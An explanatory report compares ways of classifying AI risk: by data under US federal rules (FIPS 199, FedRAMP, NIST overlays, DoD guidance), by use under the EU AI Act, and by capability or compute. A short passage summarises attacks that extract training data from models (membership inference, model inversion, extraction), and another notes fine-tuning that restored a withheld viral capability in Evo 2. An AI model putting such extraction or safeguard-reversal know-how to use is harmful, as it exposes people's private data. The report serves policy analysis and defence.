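# Classifying AI risk by data, by use and by capability

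## What a risk classification does, and what it can be based on

An AI risk classification is a rule that sorts AI systems into tiers and attaches heavier duties to the higher ones. A company whose product is near the top may have to follow a set procedure for managing risks, write technical documentation and let outsiders check the result, while a company whose product is in the lowest tier may have no duties.

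Regulators and companies currently classify AI systems by risk in three main ways. US federal agencies classify a system mainly by the data it handles. The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, classifies most products by their use. The companies that build the most advanced models classify them by what they can do, as does a separate chapter of the Act. The same product can fall in the top tier under one scheme and the bottom tier under another, so the choice of scheme determines which products the authorities watch.

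### Why rules sort systems at all

Close oversight costs money and time, both for providers, who develop AI systems and place them on the market, and for supervisors. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) on simplifying EU digital law estimates that providers would together spend at most €100 million to €500 million a year on the duties for high-risk systems, plus around €100 million on verification. Documentation and information duties come to about €8,000 per high-risk system. The Commission also estimated that a new remit to supervise several hundred AI systems would require 53 extra full-time staff at the EU level.

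These are planning figures, and some have little evidence behind them. To estimate how many companies might have to register a high-risk system, the Commission started from roughly 222,750 EU companies with ten or more employees that use AI. With no count to work from, it assumed that a third of them also develop AI and that a tenth of those have a high-risk application, which gives 7,425. Sorting AI by risk would still make sense if the numbers were far off, because most AI products are mundane and an €8,000 file on each would add very little safety. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists spam filters, product suggestions and AI in computer games among the great majority of applications that pose no particular risk.

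Legislators try to make duties rise with risk. In *Recital 26* of the AI Act (European Commission online edition), EU legislators said that the type and content of the rules should follow the intensity and scope of the risks. In *Risk-based regulation*, Julia Black (2010) examined the practice of eleven regulators in four countries, in fields such as food safety and financial markets. She concluded that regulators who work this way have to take risks themselves, because they choose which kinds and levels of risk to tolerate. Some harm will come from the tier they leave alone.

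### The definition of risk, and why nobody can simply apply it

*Article 3* of the Act, in the European Commission's edition, defines risk as the "combination of the probability of an occurrence of harm and the ..." of that harm. This appears to call for estimating probability and severity for each system, combining them, and sorting systems by the result. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) examined the definition term by term and found that each term has several readings, which can put the same system in different tiers.

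The probability of harm depends on which event an assessor counts. Suppose one chatbot conversation in a million leads to harm, independently of the others. The probability of harm in any single conversation is negligible, but the probability of at least one harm in a year with a million conversations is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. With ten million conversations, it is close to certainty. Rare events are also hard to assess because there are few or no past cases to count. No one has a record of past cases that shows how likely an AI system is to help someone make a biological weapon. An analyst who relies strictly on past frequency will estimate the probability as zero, while one who starts from a prior estimate will reach a different figure.

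There is no common unit for severity. Money works as a measure of property damage but works badly for harm to free expression or the right to a fair trial, and the Commission conceded in its original impact assessment that it could not put a monetary value on effects on fundamental rights. Courts do award money for some of these harms. In one case that Gasiola and colleagues cite, the EU's court awarded €400 to a person whose data the Commission had unlawfully transferred abroad. But that award doesn't give an assessor a scale for comparing the harm with a wrongful arrest.

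Then there is the word "combination". The usual reading is expected harm, the sum over all possible events of probability times severity:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

On this reading, a one-in-ten chance of a harm of size 10 is the same risk as a one-in-a-million chance of a harm of size 1,000,000, though many people would want the second treated more strictly. A regulator could instead rate severity first and estimate probability only for systems above some level of severity, or do the reverse, and the order affects which systems are selected. Gasiola and colleagues think the severity-first reading fits the Act best, because the Act bans some practices however improbable the harm. They also think assessors could rank harms on a coarse scale, but they found no official method for calculating risk anywhere from the 2021 impact assessment to the Commission's recent guidelines.

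Other industries set numerical limits on risk. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give the example of US aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in ten thousand per plant is unacceptable. Each rule specifies one event and one unit of exposure, and a general chatbot has no obvious equivalent of either. Koessler and colleagues favour risk thresholds for AI, but they judged that estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions.

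Estimating risk directly takes a lot of work, even in a single field. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried it for cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. For each of nine attack scenarios, they estimated how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a success does, first without AI and then with AI of a given test score. Nine security experts gave two rounds of estimates, with a discussion in between, for just one of the scenarios. To cover more scenarios, the team had language models play the experts, and the models' estimates of total risk were lower than the humans'. AI raised the estimated harm in seven scenarios, but Murray and colleagues advised against using the exact figures for decisions. An authority could not repeat this for thousands of products, most of which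 could cause quite different harms.

### Data, use and capability as stand-ins

Regulators instead use a proxy, something easy to observe that stands in for a risk that is hard to observe. The proxy supplies the trigger, which is the fact about a system, a model or a developer that makes a duty apply.

A classification that uses data as a proxy for risk rates a system by how bad it would be if the information it stores or processes leaked, changed or became unavailable. US federal rules express this as an impact level of low, moderate or high. An office assistant that summarises patients' medical records would rate higher than the same assistant summarising canteen menus. This approach is attractive because an organisation usually knows, or can find out, what data it holds.

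Use-based schemes classify a system by the decision or task it is used for. A program that ranks pieces of writing is harmless when it ranks film reviews, but may deprive someone of a livelihood when it ranks job applications. The EU AI Act lists such sensitive uses, and a system with a listed use is high-risk by default, whatever its technical design.

Capability-based schemes classify a model by what it could do in anyone's hands, regardless of the customer's purpose. A chatbot used mostly for recipes and wedding speeches may also be able to find a flaw in a bank's software, and someone planning to rob the bank has no reason to state that purpose truthfully. Developers therefore test for the ability itself and set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. Koessler and colleagues consider capability easier to evaluate than risk, but Murray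 and colleagues call it an imperfect proxy for risk because the harm also depends on who the attackers are, what they aim at and how well the target defends itself.

Thorough testing is slow and can't be done before a model exists, so many rules use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in FLOP. Compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and either proxy can be wrong. A model with a large training run may turn out unremarkable, while a specialised model with a small one may be dangerous. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that systems trained on certain kinds of data might have dangerous abilities in some areas while scoring poorly on general tests. Training compute also excludes inference, the computing a model does when it runs. *Beyond Training* (2026), a comparison of existing compute rules, found none that attaches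 a duty to inference. It concludes that compute remains a useful first screen, roughly the view Koessler and colleagues had reached two years earlier.

### Drawing a line through a continuous risk

A scheme that relies on a number needs a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested in September 2024, gives the fullest general account of thresholds in AI policy. It defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that gives more scrutiny to whatever exceeds a set value, and it identifies two built-in flaws. First, most risks vary continuously, while a threshold divides them at a single point. US law, for instance, requires heightened supervision of banks with at least $250 billion in assets, but a bank with $249 billion can hardly be much safer than one with $251 billion. Second, thresholds favour whatever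 people can measure, even when that is a small share of the danger.

The result is two kinds of error. The scheme can miss a harmful system by leaving it in a low tier, or raise a false alarm by putting a harmless system in a high one. Lowering the cut-off catches more systems of both kinds, and raising it catches fewer, so a regulator needs a better proxy to reduce both errors. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that people differ in which error they will tolerate. False alarms are also easier to notice, because the affected company bears the cost immediately and knows whom to complain to. A miss may never be discovered unless someone is hurt and an investigator traces the injury back to the system.

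Bommasani and colleagues advise choosing a metric that suits the rule's purpose. A legislator who wants to spare start-ups can count employees or revenue. One who worries about misuse should look at test results for the relevant ability, and one who worries about large-scale disruption should look at how many people depend on the model. They conclude that no single metric is enough, because most laws have several purposes.

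In practice, existing regimes mix their triggers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, describes one law that regulates AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability. (A general-purpose model can competently do a wide range of tasks and go into many products.) Even the capability part mixes triggers. When the Commission decides whether such a model poses "systemic risk", it can weigh training compute, test results, the size of the training data, and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users, which measures reach. "Data-based", "use-based" and "capability-based" thus name the dominant trigger in a scheme, since few schemes use only one.

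### Four questions to ask of any scheme

Schemes that share a trigger can still differ greatly in what they classify, when they classify it, who does the classifying, and what evidence the classification is based on.

The first mostly concerns models and systems. A model is the trained network itself, before anyone builds it into a product. A system is the model together with the software, data, tools and permissions it is used with. The EU legislators made this distinction in Recital 97, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. They wrote that a model is an essential component of a system but needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. According to the European Commission, an AI agent, which carries out tasks with some independence, typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as a system.

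In practice, the boundary between an AI model and an AI system is often unclear. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, collected 83 definitions of an AI system and related terms but only 43 of AI models, and many of them are vague about the boundary. The paper's cases show why the distinction matters. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material, and found the application at fault because its components had elicited the material from the model. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over the personal data used to train the underlying model. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures, but the data may well have stayed in the model, since changes to the service could not remove it.

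The timing of a classification limits what a rule can require. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but learns test results only once there is a model to test, and the effect on the public only after release. The measures closest to actual harm are therefore available last. A legislator cannot sensibly require a company to take care over training data if the company learns that its model is in a high tier a year after launch.

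The provider, the deployer or an authority may classify a system. In EU law, the deployer is the party that uses a system under its own authority. Bommasani and colleagues warn, based on an earlier AI rule in New York, that a rule may fail through widespread "null compliance" if companies alone decide whether it covers them. When a company has done nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it is breaking the rule or has judged itself out of scope.

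The evidence for a classification varies just as much. Outsiders with access to a model can rerun a test of its abilities. They may need to monitor the machines to check a compute figure, and they may be unable to observe the size of a training set at all. In use-based schemes, much of the evidence is documentation. Article 3 of the AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation, so classification starts from the provider's own description.

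## Classifying by the data a system handles

Since 2004, US federal agencies have rated computer systems by the information in them. They now rate their AI systems the same way.

### How an agency rates a system

Congress laid the basis for the method in the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 (FISMA), which it updated in 2014. The Act required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards agency, to write a standard for categorising all federal information and systems, recommend which kinds of information belong in each category, and set minimum security requirements for each. NIST published the standard in 2004 as *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, usually known as FIPS 199. It binds agencies and covers systems that contractors run for them. Classified information and national security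 systems have separate rules.

An agency begins by listing the information types in a system. An information type is a category such as medical, financial or investigative information, and either a law or the agency itself can define one. For each type, officials consider three kinds of security failure. A loss of confidentiality is unauthorised disclosure, a loss of integrity is unauthorised modification or destruction, and a loss of availability is a disruption of access. They rate each by the harm it could do to the agency's operations, its assets or individuals:

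- **Low** means a limited effect. The agency can still do its main work, though noticeably less well, and any damage, financial loss or injury is minor.
- **Moderate** means a serious effect. The agency works significantly less well, or people suffer significant harm short of death or life-threatening injury.
- **High** means a severe or catastrophic effect. The agency can't perform at least one of its main functions, or people die or suffer life-threatening injuries.

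NIST attached no figures to "minor", "significant" or "major", so officials have to judge them in context.

The system's rating on each objective is then the highest rating that any of its information types has on that objective. NIST calls this the high-water mark. In one of its examples, a purchasing system holds sensitive contract information, with moderate confidentiality and integrity and low availability, and routine administrative information that is low on everything. The result, in the standard's notation (SC stands for security category), is:

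SC acquisition system = {(confidentiality, MODERATE), (integrity, MODERATE), (availability, LOW)}

Officials may mark confidentiality "not applicable" for a type of information that is already public, but not for a whole system, because every system contains things that need protection, such as password files.

Agencies next reduce the three ratings to one impact level. Under NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), or FIPS 200, this level is the highest of the three, so a single high rating makes a system high-impact. "High-impact AI" is a separate federal label that depends on use. The impact level determines which baseline, or starting set of security controls, the agency must adopt. One such control is least privilege, which gives each user and program only the access it needs. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and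 Organizations* (2020) contains a baseline for each impact level and a privacy baseline that applies to every system. Agencies can tailor these baselines, and specialists can write an overlay, a ready-made adjustment for a particular technology or setting.

Officials rate a system by assuming a security failure has happened and judging how bad it would be. The rating therefore doesn't depend on probability, which is the hardest part of the usual definition of risk to estimate. Officials consider threats and vulnerabilities later, when they assess the system's risk.

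### FedRAMP and its new classes

Agencies rent much of their computing from cloud companies. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews a cloud service once so that many agencies can rely on the result. It used to label services Low, Moderate or High, in line with FIPS 199. A May 2026 preview of new rules replaced these labels with four Certification Classes, A to D, according to FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026).

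A class shows how much evidence a provider has agreed to supply about its security. A company with excellent security may settle for Class A or B to keep its government prices close to its commercial ones. In its guidance on the classes, FedRAMP warns agencies not to treat them as one-for-one replacements for the old levels, though it has sometimes presented them that way itself. In a July post about 20x, its newer certification route, FedRAMP (2026) described Class B as an updated version of Low and Class C as the replacement for Moderate.

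| Class | What FedRAMP presumes the evidence is adequate for |
|---|---|
| A | Pilots, testing and uses with very low risk, such as processing public information |
| B | Most low-impact systems, and some moderate or high ones with extra controls |
| C | Most low- and moderate-impact systems, and some high ones with extra controls |
| D | Most systems at any impact level |

The provider chooses the class. FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Class* advises a provider that already has agency customers to start with the lowest class that meets those customers' requirements. An agency still has to rate its own system under FIPS 199, so a Class C certificate for an AI service doesn't determine the impact level of a system the agency builds on it.

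### A benefits chatbot, and the same chatbot with a stronger model

Suppose an agency puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about public benefits. It draws on published guidance about food aid and unemployment pay and has no access to anyone's case file.

The agency doesn't have to rate its information from scratch. Stine, Kissel and colleagues (2008), in *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Information Systems to Security Categories*, list the government's common information types with a provisional rating for each. They recommend low on all three objectives for official information meant for the public, for customer service information, and for information about food assistance and unemployment compensation. Since the guidance is already public, the agency can mark its confidentiality as not applicable:

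SC published guidance = {(confidentiality, NA), (integrity, LOW), (availability, LOW)}

SC customer questions = {(confidentiality, LOW), (integrity, LOW), (availability, LOW)}

SC benefits chatbot = {(confidentiality, LOW), (integrity, LOW), (availability, LOW)}

This makes the chatbot a low-impact system. Another agency might rate integrity as moderate because people may act on altered information, as Stine and colleagues point out. In one of its examples, NIST rated both integrity and availability as moderate for public information on a web server. The agency in this example keeps the low rating because its caseworkers decide every claim without using the chatbot.

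If the agency later connects the chatbot to applicants' files, the rating changes. Those files contain identity, income and entitlement information, and Stine and colleagues recommend moderate on all three objectives for each:

SC benefits chatbot with case files = {(confidentiality, MODERATE), (integrity, MODERATE), (availability, MODERATE)}

The system is now moderate-impact, although the model is exactly as capable as before.

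The agency could instead keep the chatbot limited to public guidance and replace its model. The original model could do little more than find passages and rephrase them. The new one can write working attack software and coach a user through a laboratory procedure. The chatbot still uses the same documents and receives the same kinds of question from the public. Since the information types are the same, every rating can stay the same, and the chatbot is still a low-impact system.

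A footnote in FIPS 199 explains why the standard rates systems only by the information they handle. NIST recognised that a system also includes programs, and that running programs need protection and could have their own ratings. It left these ratings out "in the interest of simplification", assuming that the information ratings already cover the worst case. That assumption was reasonable for a payroll database, where most of the harm a program can do is to the payroll. It is much weaker for a general-purpose model, because someone can misuse the model's abilities without touching the agency's records.

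Officials may raise a rating that looks too low. In another of NIST's examples, the managers of a power plant raise the confidentiality rating of its control system from low to moderate because they think a leak about the system itself would do more harm than the data ratings indicate. An agency could do the same for a system with a powerful new model, and could also count the model as a new source of vulnerabilities when it assesses risk. But no step in the procedure requires officials to find out what the model can do, so an agency that follows it correctly can give both chatbots the same rating.

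### The case for rating data

For many government systems, the data are the main thing at risk. A thief who breaks into a benefits assistant wants the Social Security numbers, and the quality of the model makes little difference to what the thief can do with them.

While it is still designing a system, an agency also knows which records it plans to connect, so it can choose the security controls before it builds anything. Capability tests have to come later, and an agency that buys access to someone else's model may never run them itself.

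The method is also uniform. Agencies apply the same three objectives and definitions to payroll, patient records and power distribution, so they can report on their security to Congress and the White House budget office in comparable terms. Information may already carry a label that helps agencies rate it. NIST's *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024), a working draft of a revision, describes how agencies each used to follow their own practices for sensitive but unclassified information. A common programme now covers more than 100 departments and agencies, and information under it should have at least moderate protection for confidentiality. The catalogue of information types has also lasted. Slides from NIST's *Federal Cybersecurity and Privacy Professionals Forum* (2026) list the 2008 version, now a dataset, among that spring's releases.

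Officials who rate a personnel system can study a long record of data breaches and their consequences. In 2015, for example, the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people.

Officials can use the same definitions and still reach different ratings, as the two defensible answers for public web information show. Stine and colleagues describe their ratings as only a first step and tell auditors not to use them as a definitive checklist. Even so, officials who disagree about a rating are considering the same three questions.

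### The ratings already take some account of use

This scheme rates data on integrity and availability as well as confidentiality. Stine and colleagues rate information on the delivery of health care low for confidentiality, high for integrity and low for availability. Its integrity rating is high because altered information could lead to the wrong treatment and to deaths. In NIST's power plant example, the sensor readings need no confidentiality but are rated high for integrity and availability, because operators rely on them to distribute electricity to a large military installation.

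These ratings depend on how people use the information. Stine and colleagues state, for example, that the integrity rating of income information depends on what the agency uses it for. They organise their catalogue by government function, such as disaster management or law enforcement, so the name of an information type often indicates a use.

Even a confidentiality rating can depend on context. NIST's 2024 draft gives the example of three lists with the same fields, such as name, address and phone number. One list is of newsletter subscribers, another is of people who have applied for retirement benefits, and the third is of undercover law enforcement officers and could get people killed if it leaked.

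The scheme therefore picks out some of the same systems as a use-based scheme would, but only because of the harm that would follow if someone disclosed the information, altered it or blocked access to it. A system that harms people while its security is intact can still have a low rating. The 2024 draft has the same limit. In it, NIST acknowledges that privacy risks can arise without a security incident, but covers only those that come from one.

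### What NIST and the Defense Department have changed for AI

Both NIST and the Defense Department (DoD) have kept the three objectives for AI and have mostly adapted the steps after the rating.

NIST is writing a set of overlays for AI. NIST (2026) outlined its method when the project was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). It takes known attacks on AI systems, matches each to controls in its general catalogue, notes which of those controls an organisation should already have, and adapts the selection to the use in question. In the draft text on least privilege, NIST tells organisations to limit the access of models and data pipelines as well as human users.

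NIST needed a baseline to determine which controls an organisation should already have, so it assumed that the AI systems are rated moderate under FIPS 199. The outline applies this rating to two uses of predictive AI. One system predicts equipment failures from sensor data and orders maintenance, while the other scans job applicants' résumés and automates the first round of screening. The assumption is a drafting convenience, not a finding that AI systems are generally moderate-impact. NIST invited alternatives and said it would revisit the assumption.

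NIST planned to publish the first drafts by June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027, with later volumes on generative AI, AI developers and AI agents. The January outline is still the newest document on the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, as updated on 20 October 2026. NIST renamed the project because a September executive order told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

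In the July 2025 version of its guide to cybersecurity for AI, the Defense Department (DoD, 2025) tells its organisations to base a system's rating on its mission as well as on the information it processes, stores or transmits. It recommends that they also review the system's outputs, at least each time they renew its authorisation, and consider whether the outputs call for new information types or a different impact level. The authorising official, the senior person who accepts the risk of running the system, makes the decision.

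DoD requires formal authorisation for the infrastructure that hosts a model, but only a cybersecurity assessment for the model itself. The assessment goes into the infrastructure's file with a recommended categorisation, and adding a model to an approved system typically requires no new authorisation. Authorising officials are not responsible for how well a model performs, though DoD wants performance figures to inform their decisions. They may therefore learn a good deal about a model's abilities, but they have no scale for translating those abilities into an impact level.

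### Whether weights and prompts count as information

A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. The 2008 catalogue has no entry for them, and they could be classified in several ways under the existing definitions.

An agency could define weights as a separate information type, perhaps a kind of proprietary information. It could instead treat them as system information, like password files and network routing tables, which NIST says need the same protection as the most sensitive user information on the system. The weights in the public-guidance chatbot would then have a low rating, however powerful the model. Or the agency could treat the model as a running program, which has no rating.

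Newer guidance from NIST and DoD treats model weights as something to protect but doesn't give them an impact level. NIST's page for the overlay project lists weights, training data and configuration settings as components that the overlays will address. DoD includes weights in the model-related information that an organisation must deal with when it retires a system.

If a model's weights are an information type, officials have to consider what would happen if someone stole them. The theft of a model that could help people build weapons may lead to loss of life, which would make the confidentiality rating high. The data-based scheme would then take account of capability. But this works only where the agency or its contractor holds a copy that someone could steal. An agency that sends questions to a company's commercial model usually has no weights to rate. And if the developer has released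 the weights publicly, the agency can mark their confidentiality as not applicable even if the model is dangerous.

Prompts are easier to classify because NIST's 2024 draft tells agencies to identify the information types that a system takes in, stores, processes or puts out. That wording covers both a user's question and the system's answer, and each is rated by its content. A question about opening hours is rated low, while one that includes a Social Security number is rated moderate because it contains identity information.

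The agency in the benefits chatbot example never asked for personal details, but people who are worried about their benefits will type them in anyway. Stine and colleagues described a similar problem with ordinary customer service records, and said that the confidentiality impact can rise to moderate when an agency holds large volumes of information protected by privacy law. A low-impact chatbot may therefore become a moderate-impact one if the agency keeps its chat logs. The best case for classifying by data depends on officials knowing in advance what data a system will handle, and they know less when users can type anything.

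### Aggregation and inference

The high-water mark can underrate a system that combines many types of information. If a system has n information types with ratings r₁ to rₙ on some objective, its rating on that objective is max(r₁, …, rₙ). A system with twenty low-rated types is therefore rated low, even when the types together reveal something that none reveals alone.

Suppose an AI office assistant can search a staff directory, travel bookings and a schedule of building repairs. Officials might reasonably rate each of these sources as low risk. A user then asks which senior staff will be abroad next week and which of their offices will have contractors in them. The assistant can combine the sources to produce an answer that none of them contains alone, and that answer would help a thief or a spy.

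Security officials knew about aggregation long before language models. Stine and colleagues tell agencies to consider a system's "aggregate information content" as well as each type of information separately. In the 2024 draft, NIST notes that some information types create no privacy risk until someone combines them with others, and it lists aggregation among the factors to consider before finalizing a system's rating. DoD wants data security plans to cover aggregation. But none of them offers a formula for it, so someone has to notice the dangerous combination and raise the rating by hand.

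AI makes this harder because it can combine the information itself. An analyst once needed access to all the files and several hours to work through them. A model can do the same work in seconds for anyone allowed to query it, and a stronger model can infer more from the same files. Replacing the model made no difference in the chatbot example because little can be inferred from published leaflets. But if an assistant searches dozens of internal databases, a better model may produce outputs more sensitive than any input, and officials who count outputs as information should then raise the rating.

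A related problem is that a model can reveal its training data. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* reports that the US National Security Agency and its partners warn of three attacks that exploit this. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. In model inversion, the attacker uses the model's responses to reconstruct features of the data, and in training-data extraction the attacker gets the model to reproduce parts of it. An agency that trains a model on sensitive case files should assume that the model may expose them, even after the agency has deleted the files from the rest of the system.

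DoD's recommendation to review outputs is the most direct remedy in the federal guidance. However, reviewers can examine outputs only once the system is running, and they can check only a sample of what users might ask for. An agency that relies on such reviews loses part of the main advantage of classifying by data, which is knowing the rating before deployment.

### Two other ways to classify by data

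The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also singles out special categories of data. These are data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Organisations may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The rule covers everyday processing, so an organisation can break it without a leak or intrusion.

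European law also deals with inference more directly than the US ratings do. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law under which an authority published officials' declarations of interests online. The court held that the name of an official's spouse or partner can fall within the special categories because readers can deduce sexual orientation from it. This protects sensitive facts that data reveals only indirectly, but it could make the special categories too broad to distinguish between systems as models get better at inference. If a model can infer illness from a shopping history, for example, many ordinary records could count as health data.

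The GDPR considers the scale and use of processing as well as the kind of data. An organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people and the measures against them, when its processing is likely to create a high risk. The regulation's examples include large-scale processing of special categories of personal data, large-scale monitoring of public places, and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to legal or similarly significant decisions. None of these examples covers what a model could do if someone else used it, and the GDPR doesn't apply to a chatbot that processes no personal data.

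Some biosecurity researchers have recently proposed grading biological datasets by the dangerous abilities that a model could learn from them. FIPS 199 and the GDPR, by contrast, protect people and organisations from what others might do with information about them. The proposed levels are loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Most biological data would stay open. The strictest controls would apply to a narrow group, such as experimental results that link changes in a virus's genes to how easily it spreads or how well it evades immunity.

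Some evidence suggests that withholding data can limit what a model learns. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the tree of life, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the model performed poorly on those viruses. Other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training it further on viral data. The safeguard is therefore fragile once a model's weights are public, but the researchers needed viral data to undo it, which supports the case for controlling that data.

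Such levels would use data as a proxy for capability, whereas the federal ratings have no such proxy. They can work only where a dangerous ability depends on scarce data that someone can still control. Data that are already public are hard to withdraw, and some abilities don't depend on scarce data at all. For example, a model can learn to find flaws in software from ordinary code, which is available almost everywhere.

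## Classifying by what a system is used for

The use-based tiers of the EU AI Act cover the harm to applicants who miss out on a job because software ranked them unfairly. A security rating leaves out this harm if the software's data stayed safe.

### The tiers of the AI Act

The highest tier consists of practices the Act bans. The European Commission counts nine, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases and, since 2 December 2026, systems that make intimate images of people without their consent.

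The next tier covers high-risk systems. Companies may sell and use them, but the provider must manage their risks, control the quality of their training data, write technical documentation and design them so that people can oversee them. In the tier below, the main duty is transparency. For example, the provider of a chatbot must make sure that users know they are dealing with a machine. Most systems are in the lowest tier, which carries no such duties. The Act's rules for general-purpose models are separate from these tiers.

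The same technique can fall into different tiers depending on where it is used. Emotion recognition is banned in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety purposes, but is classed as high-risk in most other settings.

Article 6 of the Act sets out two ways a system can count as high-risk, through product-safety law or through a list of sensitive uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, gives the most detailed account of both, with worked examples. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority, but national supervisors are likely to use them as a starting point.

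The Commission does not appear to have adopted final guidelines as of early December. Businesses had until 23 July to suggest changes to the draft, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year.

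### The product-safety route

Annex I of the Act lists EU laws on the safety of products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product. That law must also require an outside body to assess the product before it goes on sale.

According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the draft's examples include collision detection in a machine, which is a safety component, and music recommendation in a toy, which is not.

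The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adjusted this route in July 2026. A component now counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used only for non-safety purposes such as convenience, performance or quality control do not count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Software that adjusts a lift's speed to shorten waiting times would therefore not count if a fault could only make people wait longer, but would if a fault could injure them. The regulation also excludes products that need an outside assessment solely for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

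Not every high-risk system is subject to the full set of duties. For products in Section B of Annex I, which covers sectors such as aviation and motor vehicles, most of the Act does not apply directly, and the requirements have to come from the sector's own laws. For the other products, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which of the Act's duties can be limited because product law already gives equal protection.

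### The eight areas of Annex III

Annex III covers systems that are risky because of the decisions they feed into. It has eight areas:

1. biometrics
2. critical infrastructure
3. education and vocational training
4. employment, the management of workers and access to self-employment
5. essential private and public services and benefits
6. law enforcement
7. migration, asylum and border control
8. the administration of justice and democratic processes

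Each of these areas contains a closed list of uses, so a system is not high-risk merely because someone uses it in that area. In employment, the listed uses include targeting job advertisements, filtering applications, evaluating candidates, deciding on promotions and dismissals, and monitoring performance. A program that answers a new employee's questions about company policy is in the same area but is not on the list. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses through secondary legislation if they meet conditions set out in the Act.

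Whether a system is on the list can depend on small differences in who uses it and for whom. In the draft, the European Commission treats software that an employment agency uses to match jobseekers with vacancies as high-risk. Software that a jobseeker uses to rank vacancies is not on the list, because the jobseeker controls it and only the jobseeker sees the results. An accounting firm that uses AI to detect money laundering is meeting its own legal obligations, so the system isn't high-risk as a law enforcement tool, though it could be if the police had delegated the work to the firm.

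The biometrics area also depends on data. The list includes a camera system that tracks a suspect by comparing faces with a database, but not one that tracks someone by their red scarf, because a scarf is not biometric data. The person with the scarf may be watched just as closely.

### The filter and the profiling rule

Annex III would catch many clerical tools if nothing limited it. Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a system with a listed use if the system is meant to do any one of four things:

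- (a) Perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for or detecting duplicate documents. A system that scores documents, or labels them more or less useful, goes beyond this.
- (b) Improve the result of a human activity that is already complete, for example by flagging contradictions in a finished decision. It may refine the result but not replace it with a substantially different one.
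- (c) Detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews the matter. A check for inconsistencies in a teacher's grading is one example.
- (d) Prepare for an assessment, for instance by finding the legal provisions that an official will need. A recommendation about the particular case is no longer preparation.

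The European Commission wants providers to read these conditions narrowly and always consider whether the system materially influences a decision. But in the Commission's reading, there is no separate step for estimating the system's risk. A system that meets a condition can be exempt even though some risk remains. A provider can therefore complete the Annex III procedure without estimating the probability or severity of any harm.

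An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, so it doesn't qualify for the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, as long as the system doesn't draw conclusions about them.

A system that profiles people cannot be exempt, even if the decision is about someone else. In one of the draft's examples, an employer uses AI to find departures from its usual hiring pattern, which could satisfy condition (c). But the system also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews, so it profiles them and cannot be exempt.

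### One CV tool in two versions

Suppose a company sells employers two versions of a tool for handling CVs. The first compares each CV with the job description and ranks the applicants. The second converts CVs into a common layout and stores them in a searchable database without scoring anyone.

| Step | Ranker | Reformatter |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an AI system? | Yes, it infers a score | Yes, if it infers how to arrange the text |
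| Is it high-risk under Annex I? | No | No |
| Does it have a use listed in Annex III? | Yes, it evaluates candidates | Yes, it analyses applications |
| Does it meet a filter condition? | No | Yes |
| Does it profile people? | Yes | No |
| Result | High-risk | Exempt, but the provider must document and register it |

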